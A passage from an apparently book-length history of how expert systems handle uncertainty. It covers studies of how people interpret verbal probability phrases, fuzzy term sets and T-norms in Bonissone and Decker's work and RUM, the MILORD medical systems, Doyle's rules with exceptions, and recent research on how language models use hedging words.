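People also use different words for the same probability. In one experiment, 20 people described in their own words 11 probabilities shown as wheels of chance, and they used 111 different phrases. In another, 21 people each picked eight phrases from a list of 64 to go with three fixed ones. Together they used 60 phrases, 20 of which only one person chose.

People differ just as much over what a given word means, and even over the shape of the curve showing how well it fits each probability. For about a quarter of the people in one study, "unlikely" fitted better the closer the probability came to 0. For two-thirds, it fitted best at some higher probability and less well below that, presumably because they would have called a chance of 1 in 1,000 something stronger than "unlikely". People also rank the phrases in different orders, so the disagreement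 is not only about how they use numbers.

Shared training may help people agree a little more on what these words mean. Danielle Timmermans found that experienced and trainee internists and surgeons interpreted phrases about symptoms similarly. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986) reports almost the same median numbers for physicians, medical students and other professionals. But groups can have similar medians even when individual doctors disagree.

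Listeners tend to take a phrase as closer to 50% than the speaker meant. Budescu and Wallsten found this when they had a forecaster describe a wheel to a listener, who could not see it and had to bid on a gamble. In about half of the cases, though, the listener's own curves showed that the forecaster's phrase fit the intended number perfectly, or better than any other in the forecaster's vocabulary. That is a good result given how many phrases the forecasters used, but a program that misread half of its expert's words would need some other safeguard.

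### How the event changes the word

Beyth-Marom's study suggests that it is a mistake to give "likely" the same number in a rule about a common infection and a rule about a rare one. When she showed the forecasters the phrases a second time, in paragraphs from their organisation's reports, they disagreed more about most phrases than when they had seen them alone. She suggested three reasons. The paragraphs contained other vague terms, such as "hostile activities", which people could interpret differently. The forecasters may have given their own opinion of the event instead of interpreting the phrase. They may also have been influenced by how good or bad the event would be.

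Later experiments changed one feature of the context at a time. People took "probable" to mean a higher probability for snow in the mountains of North Carolina in December than in October. Across nine phrases, the probability people had in mind was higher by more than 0.11 on average when the event seemed more common, and the difference was larger for phrases like "likely" than for phrases like "improbable". The number of possible outcomes also affected the meaning of "even chance", which best fitted a probability of 0.5 with two outcomes but 0.25 with four.

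The evidence conflicts on whether the severity of an event affects the probability people infer from a phrase. Weber and Hilton found that people inferred higher probabilities from phrases about more severe medical outcomes, while another study found that they inferred lower ones from some phrases. Severe illnesses tend to be rarer, so it is hard to separate the effect of severity from that of rarity. If severity does raise the inferred probability, an expert's "likely" mixes probability with danger, as MYCIN's certainty factor for *Pseudomonas* did.

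Some of these shifts may be sensible inferences rather than changes in what the word means. Someone who hears that there is "a chance" of a very rare side effect can reasonably combine the phrase with what they know about side effects and arrive at a low number. Even so, the builder of an expert system can't assign a number to a word without knowing the event it describes.

Probability phrases can also imply advice. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reviews evidence that both these phrases and numerical ranges convey more than how strongly something is expected. In one experiment, people were almost three times as likely to endorse a medical treatment that had "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although other people had given the two phrases the same probability. A number removes this hint, which is useful unless the expert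 meant to give it.

### Giving words and wanting numbers

Doyle's reluctant experts were typical. When Brun and Teigen asked 66 physicians how they would rather express a likelihood, 50 chose words. But 38 of 64 patients wanted to receive numbers. In a survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to give their opinions in words and 70% preferred to receive other people's in numbers. About a third preferred both to give words and to receive numbers, and almost nobody preferred the reverse. Those who preferred words called them easier, more natural and more personal, and those who preferred numbers called them more precise.

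Budescu and Wallsten explain the contradiction by what speakers and listeners know. Speakers know that their opinions are vague and choose words that convey this, while listeners know that people use words differently and think a number will give at least a rough idea of what the speaker meant. Beyth-Marom suspected that people like words because nobody can prove them wrong. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* quotes a published forecast for 2006 that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme would "likely" end with Tehran "eventually" backing down. It is hard to say what outcome would count against that forecast.

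An expert system takes judgements from a specialist and gives results to someone else, so the preferences suggest that it should accept probabilities as words and report them as numbers.

### Whether people reason better in words

The psychologist Alf Zimmer claimed in the early 1980s that people judge uncertainty better in words than in numbers. He argued that people were talking about uncertainty long before probability theory appeared in the seventeenth century, so answering in numbers takes them more mental effort and leaves more room for bias.

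He supported this with two experiments in German. In the first, people watched someone draw bricks and balls from one of two bins whose contents they knew, and after each draw they described the chances for the next one in words. Zimmer converted each phrase into the probability that fitted it best. These probabilities were closer to those given by Bayes' theorem than the numbers people usually give in such tasks, which tend to change too little with new evidence. In the second, 90 soldiers answered 150 questions on political science and stated their confidence in words, and they seemed better calibrated than people usually are with numbers.

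Neither experiment included a proper comparison group that answered in numbers. People also chose from only about five phrases, so the match could have come from the coarse scale instead of from better reasoning.

In 1990, Rapoport, Wallsten and two colleagues repeated the first experiment with these faults corrected. Each person judged draws of coloured balls, using words in some sessions and numbers in others, and earned money for good answers. Each person also built their own vocabulary, and the experimenters measured a curve for each of that person's 14 to 16 most-used phrases. The answers in words varied more than the answers in numbers, so on average they were further from the correct value.

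Whether words reduced the bias depended on how the experimenters turned a curve into a number. When they used the best-fitting probability, answers in words were less biased on average than answers in numbers. When they used the average of all the probabilities on the curve, weighted by fit, the two were equally biased. For the invented speaker above, these methods turn "likely" into 0.8 and 0.74 respectively, a large enough difference to make an answer look better or worse than the person's reasoning deserves.

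Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) tested the claim about factual questions. Their 21 subjects judged 600 statements, half of them true, on geography, demography and history, once in words from vocabularies they had chosen and once in numbers. Each person's answers in the two forms agreed closely. Subjects were somewhat more overconfident in words, the opposite of Zimmer's finding. They also answered "0.5" more often than "toss-up". The experimenters suggest that people with only a vague opinion choose 0.5 because it can't be far wrong, whatever the answer turns out to be. If so, some overconfidence may show up in verbal judgments but not in numerical ones.

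Decisions also turn out about equally well on average with words as with numbers. When people bid on gambles whose probabilities other people had described, the average bids and winnings were the same for both, but bids based on words had 2.44 times the variance. The equal average doesn't help a patient whose doctor reads "likely" as 0.45. The two forms also led to different choices in another experiment, where people ranked gambles mostly by the size of the prize when the probabilities were in words, and mostly by the probability when they were in numbers.

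The one clear exception involved estimates of how often an event would happen in 100 trials. Words were as good as numbers when the event had two possible outcomes, but worse when it had four. This result may matter most for medical programs, because diagnosis usually involves more than two candidates, but it comes from a single experiment.

### Fixing meanings by decree

An organisation can try to remove the differences by defining each word. For rain, US National Weather Service forecasters could describe a probability of 0.1 or 0.2 only as a "slight chance", 0.3 to 0.5 as a "chance", and 0.6 or 0.7 as "likely". Wallsten and two colleagues then asked weather forecasters about events outside their work. On average, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 0.39 when the question was whether an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken, but 0.18, well outside the official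 range, for the risk of life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Years of using the official meaning for rain had not led them to use it for all other events. A fixed vocabulary might work better in an expert system, which covers a narrower field, but MYCIN's field still included both common and very rare infections.

Readers may also never see the definitions. The US intelligence standard ICD 203 assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 5–20% for "very unlikely". In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. Some people saw the range in brackets after the phrase. Others could open a table of the ranges or hover over the phrase to see its range, and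 a control group saw only the words.

| What people saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

About half of the people who could look up the range in a table or see it by hovering over the word never did, although the hovering group had been told about it. Printing the range in the sentence was the only method that helped much.

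The overlap percentages make people's ranges look further from the official ones than they are. The researchers divided the part that two ranges share by the whole span that the two cover together. Someone who says 1–15% for "very unlikely" shares 10 points with the official 5–20%, out of 19, and scores 53%. Someone who says 60–75% for "likely" scores only 60%, although that range lies entirely inside the official one. The share of best estimates inside the official range is easier to interpret, but 18% still fell outside it, even though the range was printed in front of the people answering.

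If readers need the numbers in the sentence, a word such as "likely" adds little to the meaning, though it may make the numbers more acceptable. Members of a Canadian intelligence unit at first resisted adding figures such as "1/10" to their phrases, partly because they worried about false precision, since percentages might look scientifically calculated. According to the account that Wintle and colleagues cite, the members grew used to the figures over the eight-year trial, and the practice made people pay more attention to the judgements.

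Another approach is to let people use their own words and translate between them. Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, looked for ways to improve communication between forecasters and decision makers who use different phrases. Translation suits an expert system well, because its builder has only a few experts and could measure each one's curves. The curves would still vary with the event being judged, so the builder would have to measure them on questions from the expert's own field.

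### Language models and human norms

Interest in the old word lists has revived because language models express uncertainty in words learned from human writing. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's hedging phrases to its confidence, using the average meanings people give to 35 expressions. The phrases then have a defensible average meaning, but individual readers will still interpret them differently.

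Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models for the probability that each of 11 phrases expresses and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%. The models' answers also varied most for that word. The probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people.

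Even when people agree on what a word means, a model may not use it accurately. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the numbers people assign to 115 phrases and used them to put numbers on the hedges in answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both since overtaken by newer models. These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance.

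They then ignored the human numbers and gave each phrase a value based on how often a model's answers containing it were correct. These values predicted mistakes much better than other methods that use a single answer, and about as well as methods that need many answers to the same question. The builder of an expert system could read a human expert's "likely" the same way, as the share of things the expert called likely that came true. That would avoid asking for a number but would work only for an expert with a long record of judgments with known outcomes.

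## Reasoning with a short scale of probability words

An expert system that accepts "likely" from a specialist must still work out how certain a rule's conditions are together, pass that certainty on to the conclusion, and combine the support from different rules. Bonissone and Decker designed a method in 1985 for doing this with words. The expert picks a word from a fixed list, called a term set. The program stores a range of probabilities for each word, calculates with the ranges, and reports the word closest to the result.

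### The numbers behind the words

Bonissone and Decker wrote three term sets, with five, nine and thirteen words. The shortest consists of "impossible", "unlikely", "maybe", "likely" and "certain".

Each word stands for a fuzzy number, a range with blurred edges. Its membership function, which measures how well a probability fits the word, is a trapezoid that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, stays level, and falls again. The two ends of the flat top and the widths of the two slopes determine its shape. For "most likely", these four parameters are 0.78, 0.92, 0.06 and 0.05. The word fully fits anything from 0.78 to 0.92 and does not fit anything below 0.72 or above 0.97. A probability of 0.75 is halfway up the left slope, so its fit is 0.5.

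| Word in the nine-word set | Fits fully | Fits at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–0.02 | 0–0.07 |
| Very low chance | 0.10–0.18 | 0.04–0.23 |
| Small chance | 0.22–0.36 | 0.17–0.42 |
| It may | 0.41–0.58 | 0.32–0.65 |
| Meaningful chance | 0.63–0.80 | 0.58–0.86 |
| Most likely | 0.78–0.92 | 0.72–0.97 |
| Extremely likely | 0.98–1 | 0.93–1 |
| Certain | 1 | 1 |

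The figures come mostly from Beyth-Marom's forecasters. For most of the words, the flat top covers the middle half of their answers, and the slopes reach the ends of the middle 80%. This is a questionable use of her data. Her ranges show how much people differed from one another, whereas the program needs to know how vague one person's word is. If half the forecasters had meant exactly 0.6 by a phrase and the other half exactly 0.8, none of them would have been vague, but the flat top would still run from 0.6 to 0.8. (The figures also stay the same whatever event the word describes, although people's meanings shift with the event.)

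The scale also covers some probabilities poorly. An expert who thinks something happens 19 times in 20 has no good word for it, because 0.95 fits "most likely" and "extremely likely" only to degree 0.4 each.

Defining the nine words takes 36 exact figures, which is a little odd for a proposal meant to avoid false precision. Jain and Agogino, in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis Using Fuzzy Influence Diagrams* (reissued 2013), point out that the fuzzy approach is "by no means devoid of numerical definitions" and can be seen as a further layer of complexity on top of ordinary probabilities. But the builder sets the figures once, so the expert doesn't have to supply them, whereas MYCIN's experts had to find a number for each of several hundred rules. Small errors in the figures should also rarely matter, since the result has to move a long way before a different word becomes the closest one.

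### Combining two words

Suppose that a rule has two conditions, and that the expert or user has put a word to each. The program needs the certainty that both hold. A triangular norm, or T-norm, is a function that takes two certainties and returns such a figure. The order and grouping of the conditions must make no difference to it, raising one certainty must never lower the result, and a condition that is certain must leave the other's certainty as it was. Infinitely many functions meet these requirements. Bonissone and Decker concentrated on three:

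- T1(a, b) = max(0, a + b − 1)
- T2(a, b) = ab
- T3(a, b) = min(a, b)

The paper illustrates T1, T2 and T3 with an example adapted from Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic. At a certain college, 30% of the students are engineers and 80% are men. What percentage are male engineers? Out of 100 students, 20 are women. Even if all 20 study engineering, the other 10 engineers must be men, so the lowest possible answer is 10%, which T1 gives. T3 gives the highest possible answer, 30%, which is right if every engineer is a man. T2 gives 24%, which is right if engineering is equally popular with men and women.

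The same functions work on words if the program applies them to the ends of the ranges. For example, "small chance" fully fits 0.22 to 0.36, and "most likely" fully fits 0.78 to 0.92. With T1, the lower ends give 0.22 + 0.78 − 1 = 0 and the upper ends give 0.36 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.28. With T2, they give 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17 and 0.36 × 0.92 = 0.33. T3 takes the smaller figure at each end, which gives 0.22 and 0.36.

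| T-norm | What it assumes about the two conditions | Male engineers | "Small chance" and "most likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | They overlap as little as possible | 10% | 0–0.28 |
| T2 | They are independent | 24% | 0.17–0.33 |
| T3 | They overlap as much as possible | 30% | 0.22–0.36 |

The program calculates the slopes in the same way and then converts the new shape back into a word, a step Bonissone and Decker call linguistic approximation. It compares the shape with every word in the term set on two features, average position and area, and picks the word with the smallest weighted difference. T3's result is exactly "small chance". The program also reports "small chance" for T2, because the average position of T2's result (about 0.26) is closer to that of "small chance" (0.29) than to that of any other word, and the result is only slightly wider than "small chance". T1's result has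 an average position of about 0.17, close to that of "very low chance", but is more than twice as wide as that word. The program reports "very low chance" if position counts for much more than width, but if they count equally, "small chance" is slightly closer.

To combine two rules that support the same conclusion, the program uses a companion function, S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). The companion of T2 is a + b − ab, MYCIN's formula for combining positive evidence. This formula gave Mr. Holmes 0.95 when Dr. Watson's call (0.5) and Mrs. Gibbons's (0.9) both reported his alarm. In that case, the companion of T1 gives 1, and the companion of T3 gives 0.9, the same value as Mrs. Gibbons's call alone.

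### How many T-norms a short scale needs

Someone building a program with numerical certainties could choose any of the infinitely many T-norms between T1 and T3. Bonissone and Decker suspected that with a short scale of words most of them would give the same answers, and they tested nine T-norms: T1, T2, T3 and six others spread between them. For each term set, they combined every word with every word, itself included, and turned the result back into a word. Order makes no difference, so there were 15 combinations for five words, 45 for nine and 91 for thirteen. They counted how many answers changed from each T-norm to the next.

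With five words, only three answers changed between T1 and T3, one before T2 and two after it. The nine T-norms therefore formed three groups, and the T-norms in each group produced identical answers. Over the same range, there were 27 changes with nine words and 81 with thirteen, though these counts may include the same combination more than once.

With the longer scales, the number of T-norms a builder needs depends on how much disagreement is acceptable within a group. For nine words, three groups are enough if up to 7 of the 45 answers (15.5%) may differ slightly, but five are needed if only 3 (6.5%) may. Thirteen words need five groups even when 12% of the answers may differ. Bonissone and Decker concluded that T1, T2 and T3 are enough for any practical purpose on scales of up to nine words. But a slight difference in one combination out of six is a generous allowance, and the errors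 could build up when a program combines words many times.

They doubted that anybody would need a longer scale, because they thought it unlikely that any expert could use more than nine degrees of certainty consistently. They cited the psychologist George Miller, whose essay on the number seven, "plus or minus two", argued that people can reliably sort things along a single dimension, such as the pitch of a tone, into only about that many categories. Their argument is by analogy, and the best-trained experts seem to be an exception, since the weather forecasters made good use of eleven degrees, in steps of a tenth.

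The published version of the paper adds a second run with eleven T-norms. According to the longer text in Baumann's *Expert Systems Workshop* (1986), a volume of conference papers, the first nine left a wide gap just below T3 at high certainties, so two more were added to fill it. With nine words and a tolerance of 7%, these two form a sixth group, which disappears at 8%. The conclusion about three T-norms did not change.

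The experiment shows that coarse words reduce an infinite choice of calculations to three, but the choice among those three may still matter. When two conditions each have a "meaningful chance", their combined range is 0.26 to 0.60 under T1, 0.40 to 0.64 under T2 and 0.63 to 0.80 under T3, and a doctor might well act differently on the lowest range and the highest.

### What rounding to a word does

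Bonissone and Decker wanted every intermediate result to be a word from the list, so that certainties would keep the same form and meaning throughout a chain of rules. But replacing each result with the nearest word rounds it, and rounding at every step causes problems.

Suppose a rule has three conditions, one with a "small chance" and two with a "meaningful chance", and the program combines them using T2. If it starts with the small chance and one meaningful chance, the product runs from 0.14 to 0.29, and the nearest word is "small chance". Combining that with the other meaningful chance gives "small chance" again. If it starts with the two meaningful chances, their product runs from 0.40 to 0.64 and becomes "it may". Combining that with "small chance" gives 0.09 to 0.21, or "very low chance". The answer therefore depends on the order of the conditions. Rounding to the nearest word removes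 the freedom to regroup conditions, which Bonissone and Decker call the most crucial property of T-norms.

Rounding a result to the nearest word can also create false certainty. In the five-word set, "unlikely" fully fits 0 to 0.25. If two independent conditions are both "unlikely", T2 gives 0 to 0.06, which is closer to "impossible" than to "unlikely". But two independent events with a probability of 0.2 each will both happen once in 25 times on average, so a user would be worse off reading "impossible" than "0.04". Once the program has recorded "impossible", no T-norm can raise the certainty again, because every T-norm gives 0 when one of its inputs is 0.

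A program can avoid both problems by carrying the trapezoids through the whole calculation and choosing a word only at the end. The expert and the user would notice no difference, but the certainties inside the program would be numerical ranges, much like those of INFERNO.

### What the words leave out

T-norms can be inaccurate even without rounding. They compute the certainty of "A and B" from only the certainty of A and the certainty of B, but the true answer also depends on how A and B are related.

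A coin toss shows the difficulty. Heads up and tails up each have probability 0.5, and the probability of both is 0. Heads up and tails down also each have probability 0.5, but they are the same event, so the probability of both is 0.5. The program receives 0.5 and 0.5 in each case, so no function of those two numbers can return the right answer in both cases. T1 gives the correct result for the first pair, T3 for the second, and T2, which returns 0.25, for neither.

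Using words instead of numbers does not show how symptoms are related. An expert who calls fever "likely" and chills "likely" has not told the builder that feverish patients tend to shiver. A builder who chooses T2 assumes that the symptoms are independent, while one who chooses T3 assumes that one of them always comes with the other. The expert stated neither of these medical assumptions. Critics of MYCIN raised related objections to its formulas, which also combined certainties a pair at a time.

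Bonissone and Decker knew this, and suggested adding a small set of rules to choose between the three (or five) T-norms according to where the evidence came from and how reliable it was. In a companion paper in the workshop volume, Bonissone listed requirements for any method of reasoning with uncertainty, including that it should not assume independence in every case.

Choosing a T-norm for each rule helps, but a rule can contain more than one kind of relationship. Suppose a rule has three conditions, fever, chills and recent travel, each with a probability of 0.5. Fever and chills always occur together, and travel is independent of both. The probability of all three is 0.25, but T1 gives 0, T2 gives 0.125 and T3 gives 0.5. To get 0.25, the program would have to use T3 for fever and chills and then T2 for travel, so the builder would have to specify how every pair of conditions is related.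 That is most of the information needed for a proper probability calculation.

### RUM

Bonissone, Gans and Decker's *RUM* (1987) describes the Reasoning with Uncertainty Module (RUM), a working program that Bonissone built from these ideas. RUM gives every conclusion a lower bound, which measures how far the evidence confirms it, and an upper bound, which measures how far the evidence has failed to refute it. The two bounds are much like belief and plausibility.

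RUM no longer requires users to express uncertainty in words. Bonissone, in *Using T-Norm Based Uncertainty Calculi in a Naval Situation Assessment Application* (reissued 2013), explains that a user can enter a single number, an interval, a fuzzy number or a word from a term set, and mix them freely. This is a sensible retreat from the claim that any scheme relying on numbers is bound to fail. Experts can give a figure when they have good records and say "small chance" when they don't.

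Each rule has two strengths. Its sufficiency, s, is how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions hold, and its necessity, n, is how strongly one should deny the conclusion if they fail. When the certainty of the conditions lies between b and B, the conclusion's bounds are:

lower bound = T(s, b)

upper bound = 1 − T(n, 1 − B)

Suppose the conditions have a certainty between 0.6 and 0.8, and the rule has a sufficiency of 0.9 and a necessity of 0.5.

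| T-norm | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| T2 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| T3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Bonissone recommends choosing the T-norm for this step according to the decision maker's attitude to risk, with T1 for the cautious. But how much two conditions overlap doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Unless the builder changes it, RUM uses T3, which gives the narrowest bounds, a strange default for a program that grew out of a complaint about false precision. In the example, the conclusion ends up with exactly the same bounds as the conditions, so the rule's own uncertainty is lost.

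RUM also uses one T-norm for both ends of a range. If two conditions have certainties of exactly 0.8 and 0.7, T2 gives 0.56, with no gap between the bounds. INFERNO in effect uses T1 for the lower end and T3 for the upper, which gives 0.5 to 0.7. Bonissone and Decker had noted that T1 suits lower bounds and T3 suits upper bounds. RUM's bounds therefore reflect incomplete evidence, but not the possibility that the builder is wrong about how the conditions are related.

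For rules that support the same conclusion, Bonissone bases the choice on how the rules are related, which is a better reason. If two rules each support a conclusion to the degree 0.6, the companion of T3 leaves it at 0.6, which is right when they rest on the same evidence. The companion of T2 raises it to 0.84, which suits unrelated evidence. By default, RUM treats several applications of one rule as mostly redundant and takes the highest value. This avoids the kind of double counting that let MYCIN reach 0.875 from one piece of knowledge divided into three rules.

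When Bonissone wrote the naval paper, people still made all these choices by hand, and rules to automate them were planned for the next phase of development. The program offered five T-norms. For the college with 30% engineers and 80% men, they put the share of male engineers at 10%, 20%, 24%, 28% and 30%. The two new ones, which give 20% and 28%, are for conditions that are mildly opposed and mildly associated, respectively. A knowledge engineer who struggles to say whether a rule's strength is 0.7 or 0.8 may find it just as hard to say whether two conditions are mildly associated or unrelated.

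Bonissone tested RUM on naval and aerial problems in a simulated war game, where it helped one of the players match radar reports to ships, classify the ships and guess their intentions. Bonissone's *Now that I Have a Good Theory of Uncertainty, What Else Do I Need?* (reissued 2013) reports later applications to assistants for fighter pilots and submarine commanders. Speed mattered in these applications, and it is the best argument for combining certainties a pair at a time. RUM can update a network of rules in time proportional to the network's size, provided that no chain of rules loops back on itself. Calculating probabilities exactly can take far longer in a large network.

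One drawback of RUM is that it treats a statement and its denial almost independently. Evidence for one does not affect the figure for the other until the lower bound rises above the upper bound. The program then looks for the source of the conflict. RUM's successor, PRIMO, added rules that hold only when there is no contrary information.

### Fuzzy logic and the MILORD systems

Zadeh had a broader reason for wanting an alternative to probability in expert systems. In his foreword to a volume on the subject, he traces the problem to the knowledge base, much of which is imprecise, incomplete or not totally reliable. Bonissone's 1991 survey summarises Zadeh's view that fuzziness differs from randomness. If a doctor has not yet taken a patient's temperature, she may be unsure whether it is above 39°C. Probability applies here because the statement is either true or false. If she has read 38.6°C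 on the thermometer, she may still hesitate over whether the patient has a "high fever". She is not missing any information, but the phrase has no sharp boundary, and 38.6°C satisfies it to some degree, such as 0.7.

Combining degrees by a fixed function, such as a T-norm, is easier to defend when the degrees measure how well a vague description fits. How far a patient with a fairly high fever and a fairly bad cough counts as having "a high fever and a bad cough" is partly a matter of how people use words, so taking the lower of the two degrees is a reasonable convention that no frequency could prove wrong. But "small chance" and "most likely" describe how probable something is, and how often two such events happen together is a matter of fact. Zadeh's distinction supports using T-norms for vague descriptions, but gives little support to using them for likelihoods, which are what Bonissone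 and Decker's term sets contain.

A group in Spain built several medical programs that reason with scales of words. *A fuzzy logic approach to the management of linguistically expressed uncertainty* (Lopez de Mantaras, Meseguer and colleagues, 1988) describes their tool, MILORD, which let the expert define the list of words and offered three ways of calculating with them. Its successor, Milord II, divides a program into modules, each of which can have its own ordered list of words and its own function for "and". *Renoir, Pneumon-IA and Terap-IA* (Godo, López de Mántaras and colleagues, 2001) describes three medical systems written with Milord II.

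Several modules of Renoir, which diagnoses rheumatic diseases, use nine words: "impossible", "almost impossible", "slightly possible", "moderately possible", "possible", "quite possible", "very possible", "almost definite" and "definite". One available function for "and" takes the lower of two words, so "quite possible" and "slightly possible" give "slightly possible". This needs no numbers behind the words. The expert only has to keep them in order, which answers the complaint about 36 exact parameters better than trapezoids do. (Numbers return when a module starts from a measurement, such as a creatinine level, because the program then spaces the words evenly between 0 and 1.)

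Taking the lowest word still assumes that the conditions overlap as much as possible. If a rule has ten conditions and each is "very possible", then all ten holding together is also rated "very possible". But if the conditions are independent and "very possible" means about 0.9, the chance that all ten hold is only about 0.35.

The programs nevertheless performed well. Renoir has 1,058 rules and covers 37 main diagnoses. In a first test on 32 hospital patients, its diagnosis agreed with the patients' records 75% of the time. In a double-blind trial with 81 cases from five Spanish hospitals, the researchers grouped Renoir and 12 physicians by how similar their diagnoses were, and Renoir was near the best experts. Pneumon-IA, which names the likely cause of a pneumonia, and five specialists who had not helped build it gave opinions on 76 patients. The cause was unconfirmed in most cases, so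 Godo and colleagues measured agreement instead of accuracy. Pneumon-IA was much closer to the best specialist than to the worst, and differed less from some specialists than those specialists differed from one another.

These results show that a few ordered words can carry enough information for good diagnosis. We can't tell whether words did better than numbers would have, because nobody ran the same rules with numerical certainties. MYCIN gave good advice with numbers, and the performance of all these systems probably depends mostly on their rules.

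### Words without a hidden assumption

A program can also reason with words without assuming how conditions are related. Dubois, Prade and colleagues, in *A Symbolic Approach to Reasoning with Linguistic Quantifiers* (reissued 2013), take statements such as "most A's are B's" and "few C's are B's" and treat each word as an interval of proportions. They then calculate the lowest and highest proportion of A's that could be C's. When they turn the result back into words, they always round outwards so that they never exclude a possibility the evidence allows. For example, a result of 0.45 to 1 becomes "from about half to all", which covers 0.4 to 1. They round only at the end of the calculation because they found that rounding each product along the way made the results too imprecise.

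The words' exact boundaries matter little in their method, as long as they stay within what people would accept as the meaning. But the answers are often very loose. Suppose most of a hospital's staff are nurses and about half of the staff speak Spanish. If "most" means at least 70% and "about half" means 30% to 70%, the share of nurses who speak Spanish can be anything from none to all. In a staff of 100 with 70 nurses, there could be 30 Spanish speakers who are all among the other employees, or 70 who are exactly the nurses. Many of the combinations that Dubois and colleagues tabulate are equally uninformative unless one of the words is "all". The builder therefore faces the same trade-off between caution and usefulness as with INFERNO.

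Jain and Agogino use fuzzy numbers but keep the laws of probability. The peak of each fuzzy number is an ordinary probability and follows Bayes' theorem, and the slopes show how far the probability might be off. A diagram records which events influence which, so the program does not have to pick a T-norm.

In one example, a computer fails its final test on an assembly line. The fault lies in the logic board, which fails 5% of the time, the input/output board, which fails 1% of the time, or both. With exact figures, the probability that the input/output board has failed is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 0.17. If each figure might be off by up to three percentage points, the answer is still most likely to be about 0.17, but it can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.68. The technician also has to decide which board to send for repair first. With exact figures, starting with the logic board seems clearly better,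 with an expected cost of $226 against $285 for the input/output board. With the possible errors included, the first cost could be anywhere from $200 to $304 and the second from $235 to $300, so the better choice is no longer obvious. A program that printed only 0.17 and $226 would hide this uncertainty, but calculating the ranges takes about three times as much arithmetic.

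## Recording exceptions and reasons instead of numbers

Ranges and words still record how strongly an expert believes something. In 1983 two proposals for expert systems left out the strength and recorded what lay behind it. Doyle wanted experts to state the exceptions to their rules. Paul Cohen and Milton Grinberg, computer scientists at Stanford, wanted the program to keep the reasons for and against each conclusion. (Paul Cohen is not the Stanley Cohen who supplied MYCIN's medical rules.)

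### Rules with exceptions

Doyle proposed to keep the words of the investment adviser's rule, which recommends high technology to clients in the 50% income bracket who study market trends, and to drop the 0.8. A list of exceptions takes the number's place. He wrote his rules in the form

A \\ B ‖− C

and read this as "A without B gives C". The program draws the conclusions in C if it has concluded everything in A and nothing in B.

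Suppose the expert says that the advice is wrong for clients who need their money within a year. A then contains the two facts about income and market trends, B contains the need for money within a year, and C is the recommendation. If the program has no information about when the client needs her money, it recommends high technology. If a user later enters that she is buying a house in the spring, the program withdraws the recommendation. Doyle called this kind of conclusion a reasoned assumption.

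An expert who can't yet name any exceptions has two ways to write a rule that allows for them. A *default* rule applies unless the program has already reached the opposite conclusion, so the program recommends high technology unless it has already concluded that it shouldn't. A *defeasible* rule has a name, such as R, and applies unless the program has recorded that R is defeated. The expert can later write other rules that defeat R in particular circumstances, without rewriting R. Defeating R for one client doesn't stop it from applying to others.

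Separately written defaults can conflict. Suppose that another default recommends bonds instead of high technology to clients over 70, and that a 75-year-old in the 50% bracket studies the markets carefully. The program could adopt either recommendation without breaking a rule, so the expert has to add a rule for which default takes priority. MYCIN's arithmetic would have produced an answer for this client even if nobody had considered such cases.

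Doyle's main claim was that the numbers hide knowledge. He took an expert's statement "to degree 0.3, if A then C" to mean that she knows of many exceptions and has not yet listed them. He didn't expect her to list them on request, because people find exceptions as hard to think of as rules. He proposed that she state what is clear, watch the program work on test problems, and add the exceptions that its mistakes bring to mind. MYCIN's team found missing rules in the same way. In the end every rule has the form "usually, if A then C" or "usually, if A then not C", and the cases in between have their own rules.

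Recording exceptions and reasons takes more work at the start than writing down a number like 0.3. Doyle argued that the total work is no greater, because anyone improving a program with numerical rules also has to find the cases the rules get wrong. He had no experiment to support this, but Clancey's trouble with his rules about rain is an example, because it came from how he had divided up the cases, not from the numbers.

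The claim is less convincing for other numbers. Some of MYCIN's low certainty factors stood for connections that an expert only suspected. She had no exceptions in mind, because she didn't know whether there was a rule for them to be exceptions to.

Exceptions also make a program easier to correct. A system like MYCIN can list the rules and factors that led to 0.48, but Doyle objected that this only explains "numbers with more numbers". A program with his rules can list the assumptions behind an unlikely conclusion, and an expert who sees a false assumption knows which exception to add. If she decides that the advice about high technology should depend on the client's age, she writes a new rule for older clients and makes old age an exception to the original rule. The original rule stays in the program and applies whenever the client is young, so the program keeps a history of its revisions.

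### Recovering degrees of belief

Doyle also showed how to derive numbers from such rules. The method uses *extensions*, the sets of conclusions that the rules allow. An extension must include the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold and whose exceptions are absent. It must also exclude conclusions supported only by circular reasoning. If one rule infers that a person owns a yacht because they are wealthy, and another infers that they are wealthy because they own a yacht, the two rules alone do not establish either.

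His example has four rules about two statements, c1 and c2. Suppose c1 is "the client tolerates risk" and c2 is "the client should buy technology shares".

- Conclude c1, unless not-c1 is among the conclusions.
- Conclude not-c1, unless c1 is among the conclusions.
- Given c1, conclude c2, unless not-c2 is among the conclusions.
- Given c1, conclude not-c2, unless c2 is among the conclusions.

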